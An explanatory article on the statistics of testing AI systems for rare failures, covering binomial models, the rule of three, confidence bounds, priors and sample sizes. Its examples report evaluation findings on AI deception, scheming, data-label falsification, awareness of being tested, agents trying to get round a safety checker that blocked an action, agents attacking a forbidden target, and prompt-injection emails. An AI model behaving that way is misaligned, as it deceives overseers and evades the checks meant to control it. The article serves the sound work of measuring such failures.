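# Testing AI systems for rare errors: what tests show at failure rates of a few percent and of a fraction of a percent

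## Error rates, samples and what it means to detect a failure

Companies that build AI systems estimate how often those systems fail by giving them a set of inputs, grading the outputs and counting the failures. Testers want to know how the system will behave in all its uses outside this sample, but when failures are rare, the failure rate in the sample can differ greatly from the rate in those uses.

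A tester puts 100 prompts to each of two chatbots and takes one response per prompt. One chatbot fails in 5 percent of its responses and the other in 0.3 percent. On average, the tester will find 5 failures in the first chatbot and 0.3 in the second. An average of 0.3 means that if ten testers each put 100 fresh prompts to the second chatbot, they would find about three failures between them, and most of the testers would find none.

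Real AI systems have error rates in this range. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that 93.9 percent of ChatGPT answers had no errors when the model could search the web, so about 6 percent had an error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a lower failure rate for indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. The share of queries in which the model resisted the attack rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, so failures fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent.

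### A rate needs a unit

The error rate (or failure rate) is the long-run share of uses in which the system fails. The share of failures a tester observes would approach this rate as they kept drawing new uses of the same kind. Software engineers have long worked with almost the same quantity. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats it as the probability that a system fails on a randomly occurring demand, where an "operational profile" describes which demands arise in service and how often. Both versions are meaningful only once someone has defined what counts as one use and what counts as a failure.

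OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports, for several models, both the share of factual claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one major wrong claim. For the model o3 these were 12.7 and 22.0 percent, and for GPT-5-thinking 4.5 and 4.8 percent. So o3's error rate was about 2.8 times GPT-5-thinking's when counted by claims and 4.6 times when counted by responses. GPT-4o had a slightly higher rate of wrong claims than o3 (12.9 percent) but a lower rate of responses with a major wrong claim (20.6 percent), though gaps that small may be noise. The choice of measure also affects how large an improvement looks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that the new model's claims were 33 percent less likely to be false than its predecessor's, while its full responses were 18 percent less likely to contain any error.

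An error rate can be much higher when counted per user than per message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week, but only 0.01 percent of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are signs in users, not model failures, but the same difference arises when counting failures, because a user has many exchanges in a week and is counted if even one goes wrong.

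Failure rates differ most between single actions and whole tasks. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, systems that carry out work by calling software tools, on 206 email and calendar tasks. The best agent made 1,170 tool calls, of which 0.3 percent failed, but it failed 66.5 percent of the tasks. It averaged fewer than six calls per task, so failed calls alone could have spoiled at most about 2 percent of the tasks. The two rates differ mainly because a call fails when the software returns an error, while a task fails when the user does not get what they asked for. An agent can retrieve the wrong messages without triggering an error.

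When the definition of failure stays the same and only the unit changes, a simple formula can convert the rate, but it assumes that responses fail independently. If each of m responses fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. For the chatbot that fails on 0.3 percent of responses, the chance is 5 percent in a conversation of 17 responses. One developer counting responses and another counting conversations could therefore publish 0.3 percent and 5 percent for the same system.

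The formula's predictions are accurate in some studies and not in others. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of twenty requests. For the best model, a constant failure rate of about 2.8 percent per request predicts that 56.8 percent of chains would finish without a failure, and 55.7 percent did. The rate was calculated from the same chains, so the match mainly shows that the risk stayed level from one request to the next. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 percent of steps attempted on their own. If the steps were independent, it would have passed 35 percent of the twenty-step chains. It passed 72.7 percent, partly because the grading of chains skipped some of the intermediate checks. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found false or inconsistent content in 31.4 percent of 800 responses and in 40.8 percent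 of the 400 conversations they came from. With two responses per conversation, the formula predicts 53 percent of conversations, which is too high because the errors were clustered in the same conversations.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats multiplying per-step success rates as only a baseline. By that calculation, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would have less than a 50 percent chance of completing 69 steps without an error. But a real agent may recover from errors, and success on one step may depend on success on another. It is safer to measure the rate directly in the unit that matters, such as a whole task.

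Published results do not always allow even that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines the report that the AI company Anthropic issued with its model Claude 2. Anthropic's report gives four failures among 328 prompts. The company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the four failures are prompts, not responses. Users receive individual responses, so the failure rate per response matters to them, but nobody outside the company can work it out.

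For the two chatbots the unit is one response to one prompt.

### The observed share and the binomial model

A tester sees only the observed failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of cases, and not the true rate. On 100 prompts, the observed rate is always a whole number of percent, so the chatbot with a true rate of 0.3 percent will show either 0 or at least 1 percent, which is more than three times its true rate.

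NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in its 2026 guidance on evaluating AI. According to ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy measures performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy estimates performance across a broader population of similar questions. A true error rate corresponds to generalized accuracy because it covers the prompts the tester might have drawn as well as those in the test.

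The binomial model describes how far chance can push the observed share away from the true rate. Suppose the tester runs n independent tests, each with the same probability p of failure, and k of them fail. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so any one particular sequence of k failures and n − k successes has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Many sequences contain k failures. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose which k of the n tests fail, and the formula is

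P(k failures) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The average count is n × p, which gives the earlier figures of 5 and 0.3. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes the simple assumption behind this model, that every run has the same probability of failure. Prompts can still differ widely in difficulty, as long as the tester draws each one at random from the same large pool, because every draw then has the same overall chance of failure.

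For 100 prompts the formula gives these probabilities:

| Failures found | 5 percent chatbot | 0.3 percent chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 74.0% |
| 1 | 3.1% | 22.3% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| 3 or more | 88.2% | 0.4% |

### False alarms, power and upper bounds

Suppose the tester considers a failure rate of 0.3 percent acceptable and 5 percent unacceptable, and rejects any chatbot that fails twice or more in 100 prompts. The table shows how well this rule works.

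The chatbot with a 0.3 percent failure rate will fail twice or more in 3.7 percent of such tests, and the tester will reject it although nothing is wrong. This 3.7 percent is the false alarm probability, the chance that a test reports a problem or difference that does not exist. Testers often set it at 5 percent. The chatbot with a 5 percent failure rate will fail twice or more in 96.3 percent of tests. This 96.3 percent is the test's power, the probability that it detects a real failure rate or a real difference between rates.

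A stricter rule raises both power and the probability of a false alarm. If the tester rejects a chatbot after a single failure, power rises to 99.4 percent, but the false alarm probability rises to 26 percent. Power also depends on the chatbot's failure rate. Against a chatbot with a 1 percent failure rate, the original two-failure rule has a power of only 26 percent, so a statement that a test "has 96 percent power" is incomplete unless it includes the failure rate. Statisticians call a false alarm a type 1 error and a missed problem a type 2 error. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) follows the usual practice for planning a test, which is to fix the tolerable probability of each error and then calculate the number of cases needed.

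An upper bound works in the other direction, from a result back to the failure rates that could have produced it. Suppose a chatbot fails once in 100 prompts. If its true rate were 4 percent, it would do this well, with one failure or none, in 8.7 percent of tests. At 5 percent, the chance falls to 3.7 percent. The chance is exactly 5 percent at a true rate of about 4.7 percent, which is the upper bound at 95 percent confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result. The confidence level means that a tester who always calculates bounds this way will get one at or above the true rate in at least 95 percent of tests. If this chatbot is the one with a true rate of 0.3 percent, the bound is correct but more than fifteen times too high, and a test of 100 prompts can't give a much tighter one.

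### Three meanings of "detecting an error"

Saying that a test can detect an error may mean that it will probably produce at least one failure. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or 99.4 percent for the 5 percent chatbot and 26 percent for the 0.3 percent chatbot on 100 prompts. One failure proves that the system can fail, and it gives engineers something to examine. A test that produces none may only have been too small. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) scheduled tool failures at random at preset rates to see how a model would react. At the three lowest rates, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 percent, all 90 batches of trials contained no failures. The experimenters knew the rates were above zero because they had set them, but even at 0.1 percent, a batch of 50 trials has a 95 percent chance of containing no failures.

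A release decision usually requires an upper bound on the failure rate, to show that the rate is below a limit such as 1 percent or 0.1 percent. A test can show this even with a failure or two, provided that the upper bound is still below the limit.

A developer may also want to tell two rates apart, for example to find out whether a new version fails less often than the old one. Both results then carry sampling error. If two chatbots each fail 0.3 percent of the time and each is tested 100 times, one will show a single failure and the other none in about a third of such comparisons. A drop from one failure in 100 to none may therefore be due to chance. Kaur insists on separating this task from bounding a single rate, since a test can be large enough to bound one rate but too small to compare two.

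The sample size needed depends on what the test is meant to show. By Kaur's figures, 299 prompts give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 1 percent, but detecting a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent with 80 percent power takes about 3,679 prompts for each model. *KinyaMed* (2026) gives 720 as the number of cases needed to show, with 80 percent power, that a rate is below 1 percent if the true rate is 0.2 percent.

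### What the simple model assumes

All of these calculations take three things for granted.

The cases are assumed to be independent, meaning that a failure on one prompt does not change the chance of a failure on the next. A hundred rewordings of the same question would not be independent. *KinyaMed* acknowledges this problem in its own data. Its rows were built from a small number of seed phrases, so the number of distinct seeds is a better guide to the effective sample size than the number of rows.

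We assume that the grader, whether a person, a program or another AI model, marks all failures, and only failures, as failures. OpenAI's figure of 93.9 percent for GPT-5.2 is based on other models' judgments, and the company notes that those models may make errors.

To estimate how often a system will fail in real use, a tester needs cases drawn at random from that use. Many safety tests deliberately use hard cases instead, because they expose more failures per prompt. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6 percent of production traffic and in 5.4 percent of an adversarial set. The binomial formula applies to both figures, but only the first estimates how often ordinary users would encounter deception.

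## What a test with no failures shows

A test has a clean result when the tester sees no failures. The chatbot that fails in 0.3 percent of its responses gets a clean result in about three out of four tests of 100 prompts, so a developer with a clean result needs to know which failure rates could still have produced it. The developer can work this out with a few lines of algebra if the cases are independent, correctly graded and drawn from real use.

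A system that fails with probability p passes each test with probability 1 − p, so it passes n independent tests with probability

P(clean result) = (1 − p)ⁿ

For four failure rates and five test sizes, the formula gives these chances of a clean result:

| Tests | 5% failure rate | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.7% | 60.5% | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 36.6% | 74.0% | 90.5% |
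| 300 | under 0.001% | 4.9% | 40.6% | 74.1% |
| 1,000 | under 0.001% | 0.004% | 5.0% | 36.8% |
| 3,000 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.01% | 5.0% |

If a chatbot fails on 5 percent of prompts, a 50-prompt test will turn up at least one failure more than nine times out of ten. If it fails on 0.3 percent, the same test will turn up a failure only about one time in seven.

A system that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 tests without a failure. The chance is about the same for a failure rate of 0.3 percent over 1,000 tests or 0.1 percent over 3,000 tests, because the expected number of failures is three in each case. If a system has probability p of failing each of n independent tests, its chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, where np is the expected number of failures, and e⁻³ is 0.0498.

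To find how many tests will show at least one failure with 95 percent probability, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

This gives 59 tests for a failure rate of 5 percent, 998 for 0.3 percent, 2,995 for 0.1 percent and 29,956 for 0.01 percent. A tenfold drop in the failure rate requires about ten times as many tests. If a person needs two minutes to grade each response, the tests for 0.01 percent take about 1,000 hours to grade, and the grader will usually find only a handful of failures.

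### The rule of three

Solving the same equation for p instead of n gives the upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is nearly 2.996/n, or about 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three. After 100 tests with no failures, the upper bound is about 3 percent, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3 percent.

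Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The rule mattered in medicine because, as Kaur recounts, regulators approving early drugs treated the absence of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety, and disasters such as thalidomide led them to demand trials large enough to support the claims based on them.

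The shortcut always gives a slightly higher bound than the exact formula, so it is safe to use. For 300 tests it gives 1 percent, compared with an exact bound of 0.994 percent. For 17 tests it gives 17.6 percent, compared with 16.2 percent. Below about 20 tests, the exact formula is generally the better choice.

Zero failures in 300 tests rules out a failure rate of 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, because a system with that rate would pass all 300 only 4.9 percent of the time. The same result does not rule out a rate of 0.3 percent, because a system with that rate would pass all 300 tests 40.6 percent of the time.

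Even the claim about 1 percent can be wrong when a developer runs many tests. Suppose a company tests its model on 300 prompts in each of twenty categories of harm, and the true failure rate is 1 percent in every category. On average, about one category will show no failures by chance. If the company then announces that the failure rate in that category is below 1 percent, it will be wrong.

The rule of three is a special case of a bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, which also covers tests with failures. The earlier figure of 4.7 percent for one failure in 100 prompts came from this bound. When there are no failures, the bound is exactly the equation above. With one or more failures there is no such simple formula, so software computes the bound numerically. In 300 tests, one failure raises the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent, and two failures raise it to about 2.1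 percent.

Statistical software often reports a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, with a lower and an upper end. A 95 percent interval allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end, so for a test with no failures the upper end is about 3.7/n, or 1.2 percent for 300 trials. From the same data, an analyst using the one-sided 95 percent bound can report that the test ruled out a rate of 1 percent, while an analyst using the two-sided 95 percent interval cannot. The one-sided bound is the natural choice for a claim of safety, because only the upper end matters, but analysts need to state which one they used.

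### Combining a clean result with earlier evidence

In a 95 percent upper bound of 1 percent, the 95 percent is how often the method gives a correct bound. It is easy to misread as a 95 percent chance that the failure rate is below 1 percent. To calculate the probability that the rate is below 1 percent, the tester must also estimate how probable different failure rates were before the test. Statisticians call this estimate a prior and use Bayes' rule to combine it with the test result.

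Suppose a tester knows that a chatbot's failure rate is either 1 percent or 0.3 percent and thinks both equally likely. The chance of passing all 300 tests is 4.9 percent at the higher rate and 40.6 percent at the lower one. After a clean result, the probability that the chatbot has the higher rate is 4.9 / (4.9 + 40.6), or 11 percent. A colleague who began 90 percent sure of the higher rate would put it at 52 percent after the same test. Both calculations are correct, so the two can disagree only about whose starting estimate was better justified.

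Statisticians use more than one prior to represent having no information about the failure rate, and the choice between them affects the upper limit. One treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n clean tests, it gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is almost the same as the rule of three. Another, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight near 0 and 100 percent and gives about 1.9/n. For 300 clean tests, the two limits are 1.0 and 0.64 percent. That gap is a fair measure of how much the choice of prior alone can matter when there are no failures in the data.

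A prior is more useful when it rests on evidence, such as a long record from an earlier version of the system. Suppose a developer must show that a failure rate is below 0.1 percent. Its engineers are already 90 percent confident that the rate is no higher than 0.01 percent, but they don't specify how the other 10 percent is spread. A cautious analyst assumes the least favourable case, in which the rate is either exactly 0.01 percent or just above 0.1 percent. Reliability engineers call this approach conservative Bayesian inference. Under that assumption, 830 tests without a failure raise the probability that the requirement is met to 95 percent, whereas the classical bound would require 2,995.

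If the engineers were only 50 percent confident at the start, they would need 3,270 clean tests, more than the classical method requires. A strong prior greatly reduces the testing needed, but then most of the conclusion comes from the prior, and anyone who doubts the engineers' initial 90 percent confidence has no reason to accept the final 95 percent. An earlier version's record is also a poor guide if retraining has introduced a new kind of failure.

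A clean result changes beliefs very little when both of the rates being compared are low. Kaur gives the example of using a benchmark of 520 prompts to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.05 percent. If the two rates were equally likely beforehand, a clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to 44 percent, because a clean result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one (this is the likelihood ratio). Kaur also calculates that even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds that a model has a given harm rate rather than half that rate if the higher rate is below about 0.0014 percent.

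### Zeros that laboratories report

Many published safety tests found no failures. Readers can use the rule of three to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from each of these results, as long as the developer gives the number of cases.

One example collected in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) comes from Schoen and colleagues (2025), who trained OpenAI's o4-mini not to scheme, meaning not to pursue hidden goals by deceiving people. In one evaluation of 2,800 rollouts (complete runs of a model on a task), the trained model never misgraded. This puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.11 percent. The result is strong evidence against a rate of 1 percent but weak evidence against a rate of 0.05 percent, because a model with that lower rate would still pass all 2,800 rollouts about a quarter of the time.

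Reichherzer and colleagues write that "zero is not a rate", and their own experiment shows why this matters. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through timing, then tested whether the training had made unsafe code rarer. Two thousand rollouts typically produced no failures either before or after training. In that case, the upper bound on the failure rate was 0.15 percent for both versions, so the results didn't show which was better. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand rollouts to establish that the training had worked.

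OpenAI reports an unusually large number of zeros for GPT-6 Astra and for dots, the always-on agents that run on it. Several come with sample sizes:

| Test | Failures | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading hints and notifications | 0 in 151 tasks | 2.0% |
| Malicious emails that an AI attacker kept refining | 0 in 2,638 attempts | 0.11% |
| Malicious emails delivered in bulk | 0 in 16,600 emails | 0.018% |
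| False data labels, when the prompt explained the harm they would do | 0 in 20,000 runs | 0.015% |
| Highest-severity misbehaviour flags in simulated coding work | 0 in 54,218 tasks | 0.0055% |

The upper bounds differ by a factor of more than 300, although every test has the same observed failure rate. OpenAI reports the result for the 151 tasks as 0.00 percent, but the test is too small to justify two decimal places. An agent that fails in 1 percent of tasks would pass all 151 about 22 percent of the time.

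The bounds for the email attacks depend on what counts as one case. The 16,600 bulk emails reached the agent in 100 rollouts of 166 each, mixed with harmless mail. If attacks in the same rollout tend to succeed or fail together, the more cautious count is 100 cases, which gives an upper bound of 3 percent. The 2,638 refined attempts likewise came from 100 chains of attack. What the test shows also depends on how strong the attacker is. Kaur points out that a procedure that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about which kind is being tested. An attacker too weak to break any model would be such a procedure.

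Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether Astra would falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm. At the ordinary rate, those 20,000 runs would have contained about 34 falsifications, so the result is good evidence that the explanation changed the model's behaviour. Apollo was more cautious about what the low rates meant for alignment in general. The model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41 or 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. The upper bound on the failure rate applies to the conditions of the test, and a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test could fail more often elsewhere.

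For other tests with no failures, OpenAI's written account doesn't give the number of cases. One of these tests measures whether an agent tries to get round a block after a second model, which checks commands for safety, has stopped one of its actions. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 5 percent of rollouts and exploited gaps in the checker's setup in 0.3 percent. Astra never tried. Sol must have had at least 286 rollouts, because a single failure in 285 would round to 0.4 percent. If Astra also had 286, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1 percent. This is well below Sol's 5 percent for all attempts but about three times Sol's rate of exploiting the gaps, so a test of this size could not show an improvement on that more serious failure.

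A small test can still be convincing when the old failure rate was high. OpenAI placed a forbidden target next to some very hard hacking exercises to see whether a model would attack it when the exercise proved too difficult. Sol did so in 55.4 percent of cases and Astra in none. Astra solved the assigned exercise in 1.3 percent of cases, which implies at least 75 cases by the same rounding argument. With 75 cases, the upper bound on Astra's failure rate would be 3.9 percent, so chance could not explain the drop from 55.4 percent. OpenAI notes that the test used only two planted services and gives limited evidence about other tasks. Six days after publishing the system card, the company added a more general warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

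OpenAI also lists rates of 0.0 percent for several kinds of harm in simulated office work, including destructive actions. Because the rates are rounded, one failure in 2,001 tasks would also appear as 0.0 percent. Without the numbers of failures and tasks, a reader cannot tell whether such a figure means no failures in 200 tasks or one in several thousand.

An upper bound on the failure rate also applies only to the configuration tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model that the company releases with two levels of safeguards. A test with no failures under the stronger safeguards would give no upper bound for the version with weaker ones.

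### When the required failure rate is one in a billion

Engineers in older fields have had to do the same arithmetic for far lower failure rates. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, list some of the limits they work to. The strictest of the four international "safety integrity levels" allows one failure in 10,000 uses for equipment that operates only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown system, and one failure in 100 million hours for equipment that runs continuously. Key aircraft components must fail less than once in a billion flight hours.

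About 30,000 clean tests are enough to show a rate below one in 10,000 uses, and a determined manufacturer can run them. For continuous operation, the rule of three works with hours in place of tests. Showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single machine. Ten thousand machines running side by side would need 34 years. (The same calculation, in miles, comes up for driverless cars.)

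Butler and Finelli made this argument about software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions check one another. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million uses, and nobody has to run a test large enough to measure that rate. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. If the second version fails in just 1 percent of the cases in which the first one fails, joint failures happen once in a million uses, a hundred times more often than if the failures were independent. Measuring this overlap directly would take as much testing as measuring the rate of joint failures, which is the testing the method was meant to avoid.

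In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone with no prior information who sees a system run for a certain time without failing should give it about an even chance of running that long again, so thousands of hours without a failure are very little evidence about the next billion. The same reasoning applies to separate tests. If every failure rate was equally likely at the start, then after n clean tests the chance that the next m uses will be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 300 clean tests, the chance of another 301 without a failure is one half.

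The usual reply is that nobody certifies an aircraft on test results alone. Engineers also consider how the system was designed, who checked it and how similar systems have performed. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence counts, but doubted that anyone could measure its weight precisely enough to support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion.

Suppose that design evidence makes engineers 90 percent confident that the rate is no higher than one failure in ten billion hours. By the conservative calculation used earlier, they would still need about 830 million hours without a failure, or 95,000 years on one machine, to become 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a billion. If the design evidence had already made them 95 percent confident, they would need no testing. At these rates, the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the initial confidence is justified,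 and a feasible amount of testing can do little to check that.

Past operation is easier to count, because hours in service can be treated like hours of testing. But a thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take a thousand years to reach three billion hours. Those hours count in full only if the software and the conditions of use stay the same.

Some AI components may need the reliability of a flight computer, though most uses of a chatbot do not. Goldman and Tsotsos observe that an image classifier that fails once in 100 million images is unusable in a car that can tolerate only one failure in a billion. They recommend that testers judge a model by how it reaches its decisions rather than by measures such as accuracy. A classifier that identifies ships by the water around them may score well on a test set and still not deserve trust. Examining how a model decides provides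 a form of design evidence for systems that nobody designed line by line, and it can reveal a fault that thousands of tests without a failure would miss. But it has the weakness that Littlewood and Strigini identified. Goldman and Tsotsos concede that people differ about what a reasonable decision process looks like, and even when people agree, nobody has a reliable way to turn that agreement into a failure rate.

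## How many tests it takes to tell two error rates apart

A failure rate of 5 percent is easy to tell from one of 0.3 percent. Suppose a tester knows that a chatbot has one of these two rates, gives it 59 prompts and accepts it only if it never fails. A chatbot with the 5 percent rate will pass 5 percent of the time, and one with the 0.3 percent rate will pass 84 percent of the time. The tester can wrongly reject the better chatbot less often by using 93 prompts and allowing one failure. The better chatbot will then pass 97 percent of the time, and the worse one will still pass 5 percent of the time.

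The same test is almost useless for telling 0.3 percent from 0.6 percent. A chatbot that fails 0.6 percent of the time passes the 93-prompt test 89 percent of the time, and one that fails once in 3,000 uses passes practically always. After a pass, the tester can be fairly sure the rate is not 5 percent, but doesn't know whether it is 0.6 percent, 0.3 percent or close to zero. Developers improving a system that already works well usually need to tell rates like these apart.

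### Sample sizes for two systems

Usually nobody knows either rate in advance, so the tester has to measure both. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true failure rates of the two systems, p̄ their average, and n the number of tests of each system. For 80 percent power and a 5 percent false alarm probability, the standard formula is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

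The *Two Proportions Sample Size Calculator*, an online tool for planning clinical trials, credits this formula to a 1981 textbook by Fleiss. The formula treats the observed rates as if they followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The 1.96 comes from the false alarm probability for a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, and the 0.84 from the power.

For rates of 5 and 10 percent, the two terms in the brackets are 0.730 and 0.312. Their sum squared is 1.086, and dividing by 0.05² gives 435 tests of each system. The table applies the formula to four comparisons:

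| Rates compared | Tests of each system | Expected failures, both systems together |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 435 | 65 |
| 5% and 2.5% | 906 | 68 |
| 0.3% and 0.6% | 7,813 | 70 |
| 0.3% and 0.15% | 15,662 | 70 |

A tester needs to see about 70 failures to tell apart two rates that differ by a factor of two. That number hardly varies, while the number of tests needed to reach it varies by a factor of 36. Confirming that a rate has halved takes about twice as many tests as confirming that it has doubled, because an improved system produces fewer failures to count.

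When both rates are low, the formula simplifies to n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)², so n rises tenfold if both rates fall tenfold. Smaller improvements take far more tests to confirm. Confirming that a rate has fallen by a tenth takes about 28,000 tests of each system if the rate started at 5 percent, and about half a million if it started at 0.3 percent.

A developer can sometimes use fewer tests. If a long record has already established the old system's failure rate as 0.3 percent, only the new system needs testing, and about 8,700 tests are enough to detect a fall to 0.15 percent. Giving both systems the same prompts can also help. Suppose one system fails on 0.6 percent of prompts and the other fails on exactly half of those and on no others. Only the prompts on which the results differ help to tell the systems apart, and the first system fails on all of them. Six such prompts are enough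 for significance at the 5 percent level, and about 2,600 prompts give an 80 percent chance of finding at least six. If the two systems fail on unrelated prompts, using the same prompts for both saves almost no tests.

Telling an error rate of 0.3 percent from one of practically zero also takes about 2,600 tests, this time with any prompts. The tester needs at least six failures from one system and none from the other.

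### Where the normal approximation fails

The normal curve poorly describes a count that is usually 0, 1 or 2. Minitab, a maker of statistical software, warns that the approximation may be inaccurate when events are few, and offers Fisher's exact test as an alternative valid at any sample size. Given the total number of failures, Fisher's test calculates how often chance would divide them at least this unevenly if the two systems had the same failure rate.

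Suppose two systems are each tested 1,000 times, and one fails four times while the other never fails. The normal approximation gives a 4.5 percent chance of a gap at least this large if the true error rates are equal, so a tester using the usual 5 percent threshold would declare a real difference. Fisher's test gives 12.5 percent, because if the rates are equal, each failure is equally likely to come from either system, and all four will come from the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴.

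D'Agostino and colleagues (1988), in *The Appropriateness of Some Common Procedures*, called Fisher's test "extremely conservative" and found that the uncorrected normal test usually keeps its false alarm probability close to or below the stated level, even in small samples. Their findings hold in the example. If both systems really fail 0.3 percent of the time and each gets 1,000 tests, the normal test raises a false alarm in about 4.7 percent of comparisons and Fisher's test in about 1.2 percent. The normal test is therefore reliable on average, though it can overstate the evidence in a particular result, such as four failures against none.

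Fisher's exact test is conservative, so with 7,813 tests of each system, its power to separate 0.3 from 0.6 percent is about 77 percent instead of 80. Statisticians often allow for this with a continuity correction, a version of which appears in *Hypothesis testing and sample size considerations for the test-negative design*. The correction raises the requirement from 7,813 tests of each system to 8,466, and for 5 against 10 percent from 435 to 474. Other exact tests do not take the total number of failures as given, and *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) finds that they have more power than Fisher's. A planner who uses the corrected figure, which is 8 or 9 percent higher, will therefore have enough tests for any of these methods.

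The normal approximation breaks down when a test is too small to produce failures. With 100 prompts per system, it gives a power of about 6 percent to separate error rates of 0.3 and 0.6 percent. The real power is about 0.3 percent, because significance requires at least four failures against none, and the worse system rarely fails that often. The usual normal interval for a single rate is also unreliable when a test produces no failures. Its width depends on the observed rate, so zero failures in 300 tests give an interval from 0 to 0 percent, whereas the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 percent.

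### Precision depends on the number of failures

All of these sample sizes follow from how precisely a tester can measure a single rate. The observed rate typically misses the true rate p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), its standard error. Dividing by p gives the typical error as a share of the rate itself:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

In n tests of a system with failure rate p, the expected number of failures is np. When p is small, the precision of the estimated rate depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester sees. Four failures give the rate to within roughly 50 percent of its value, and 100 give it to within roughly 10 percent. The tester still has to run through the successes to reach those failures.

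Suppose a company wants to estimate a failure rate to within 20 percent of its value with 95 percent confidence. For a rate of 0.3 percent, that means a range of 0.24 to 0.36 percent. The margin of error, which is 1.96 standard errors, must equal a fifth of the rate, and this takes about 96 × (1 − p)/p tests, where p is the failure rate. That is about 1,800 tests for a rate of 5 percent and about 32,000 for a rate of 0.3 percent. In both cases the company would expect between 90 and 100 failures.

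For the same number of tests, a lower error rate has a smaller margin of error in percentage points but a larger one relative to the rate itself. A test of 1,000 prompts measures a rate of 5 percent to within about 1.4 percentage points and a rate of 0.3 percent to within about 0.3 points. The smaller margin can mislead, because it is about as large as the rate being measured, and the true rate could easily be close to zero or twice as high.

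### How much one result should count

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a particular result favours one error rate over another. Running 59 tests without an error favours a rate of 0.3 percent over one of 5 percent by 17 to 1, because a system with the lower rate produces that result 84 percent of the time and a system with the higher rate 4.9 percent of the time. The same result favours 0.3 percent over 0.6 percent by only 1.2 to 1, so a tester who thought those two rates equally likely beforehand would now give the lower one a probability of 54 percent.

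A tester who sees exactly one failure in those 59 tests learns nothing about whether the rate is 5 or 0.3 percent, because that result turns up 15 percent of the time at either rate. One failure is fewer than expected at 5 percent and more than expected at 0.3 percent.

A developer needs 945 tests without a failure to favour a failure rate of 0.3 percent over one of 0.6 percent by 17 to 1. But a system that fails 0.3 percent of the time has only a 6 percent chance of passing all 945, so the developer would need luck to prove such an improvement this way. It is more realistic to run enough tests to see failures from both systems and compare the counts.

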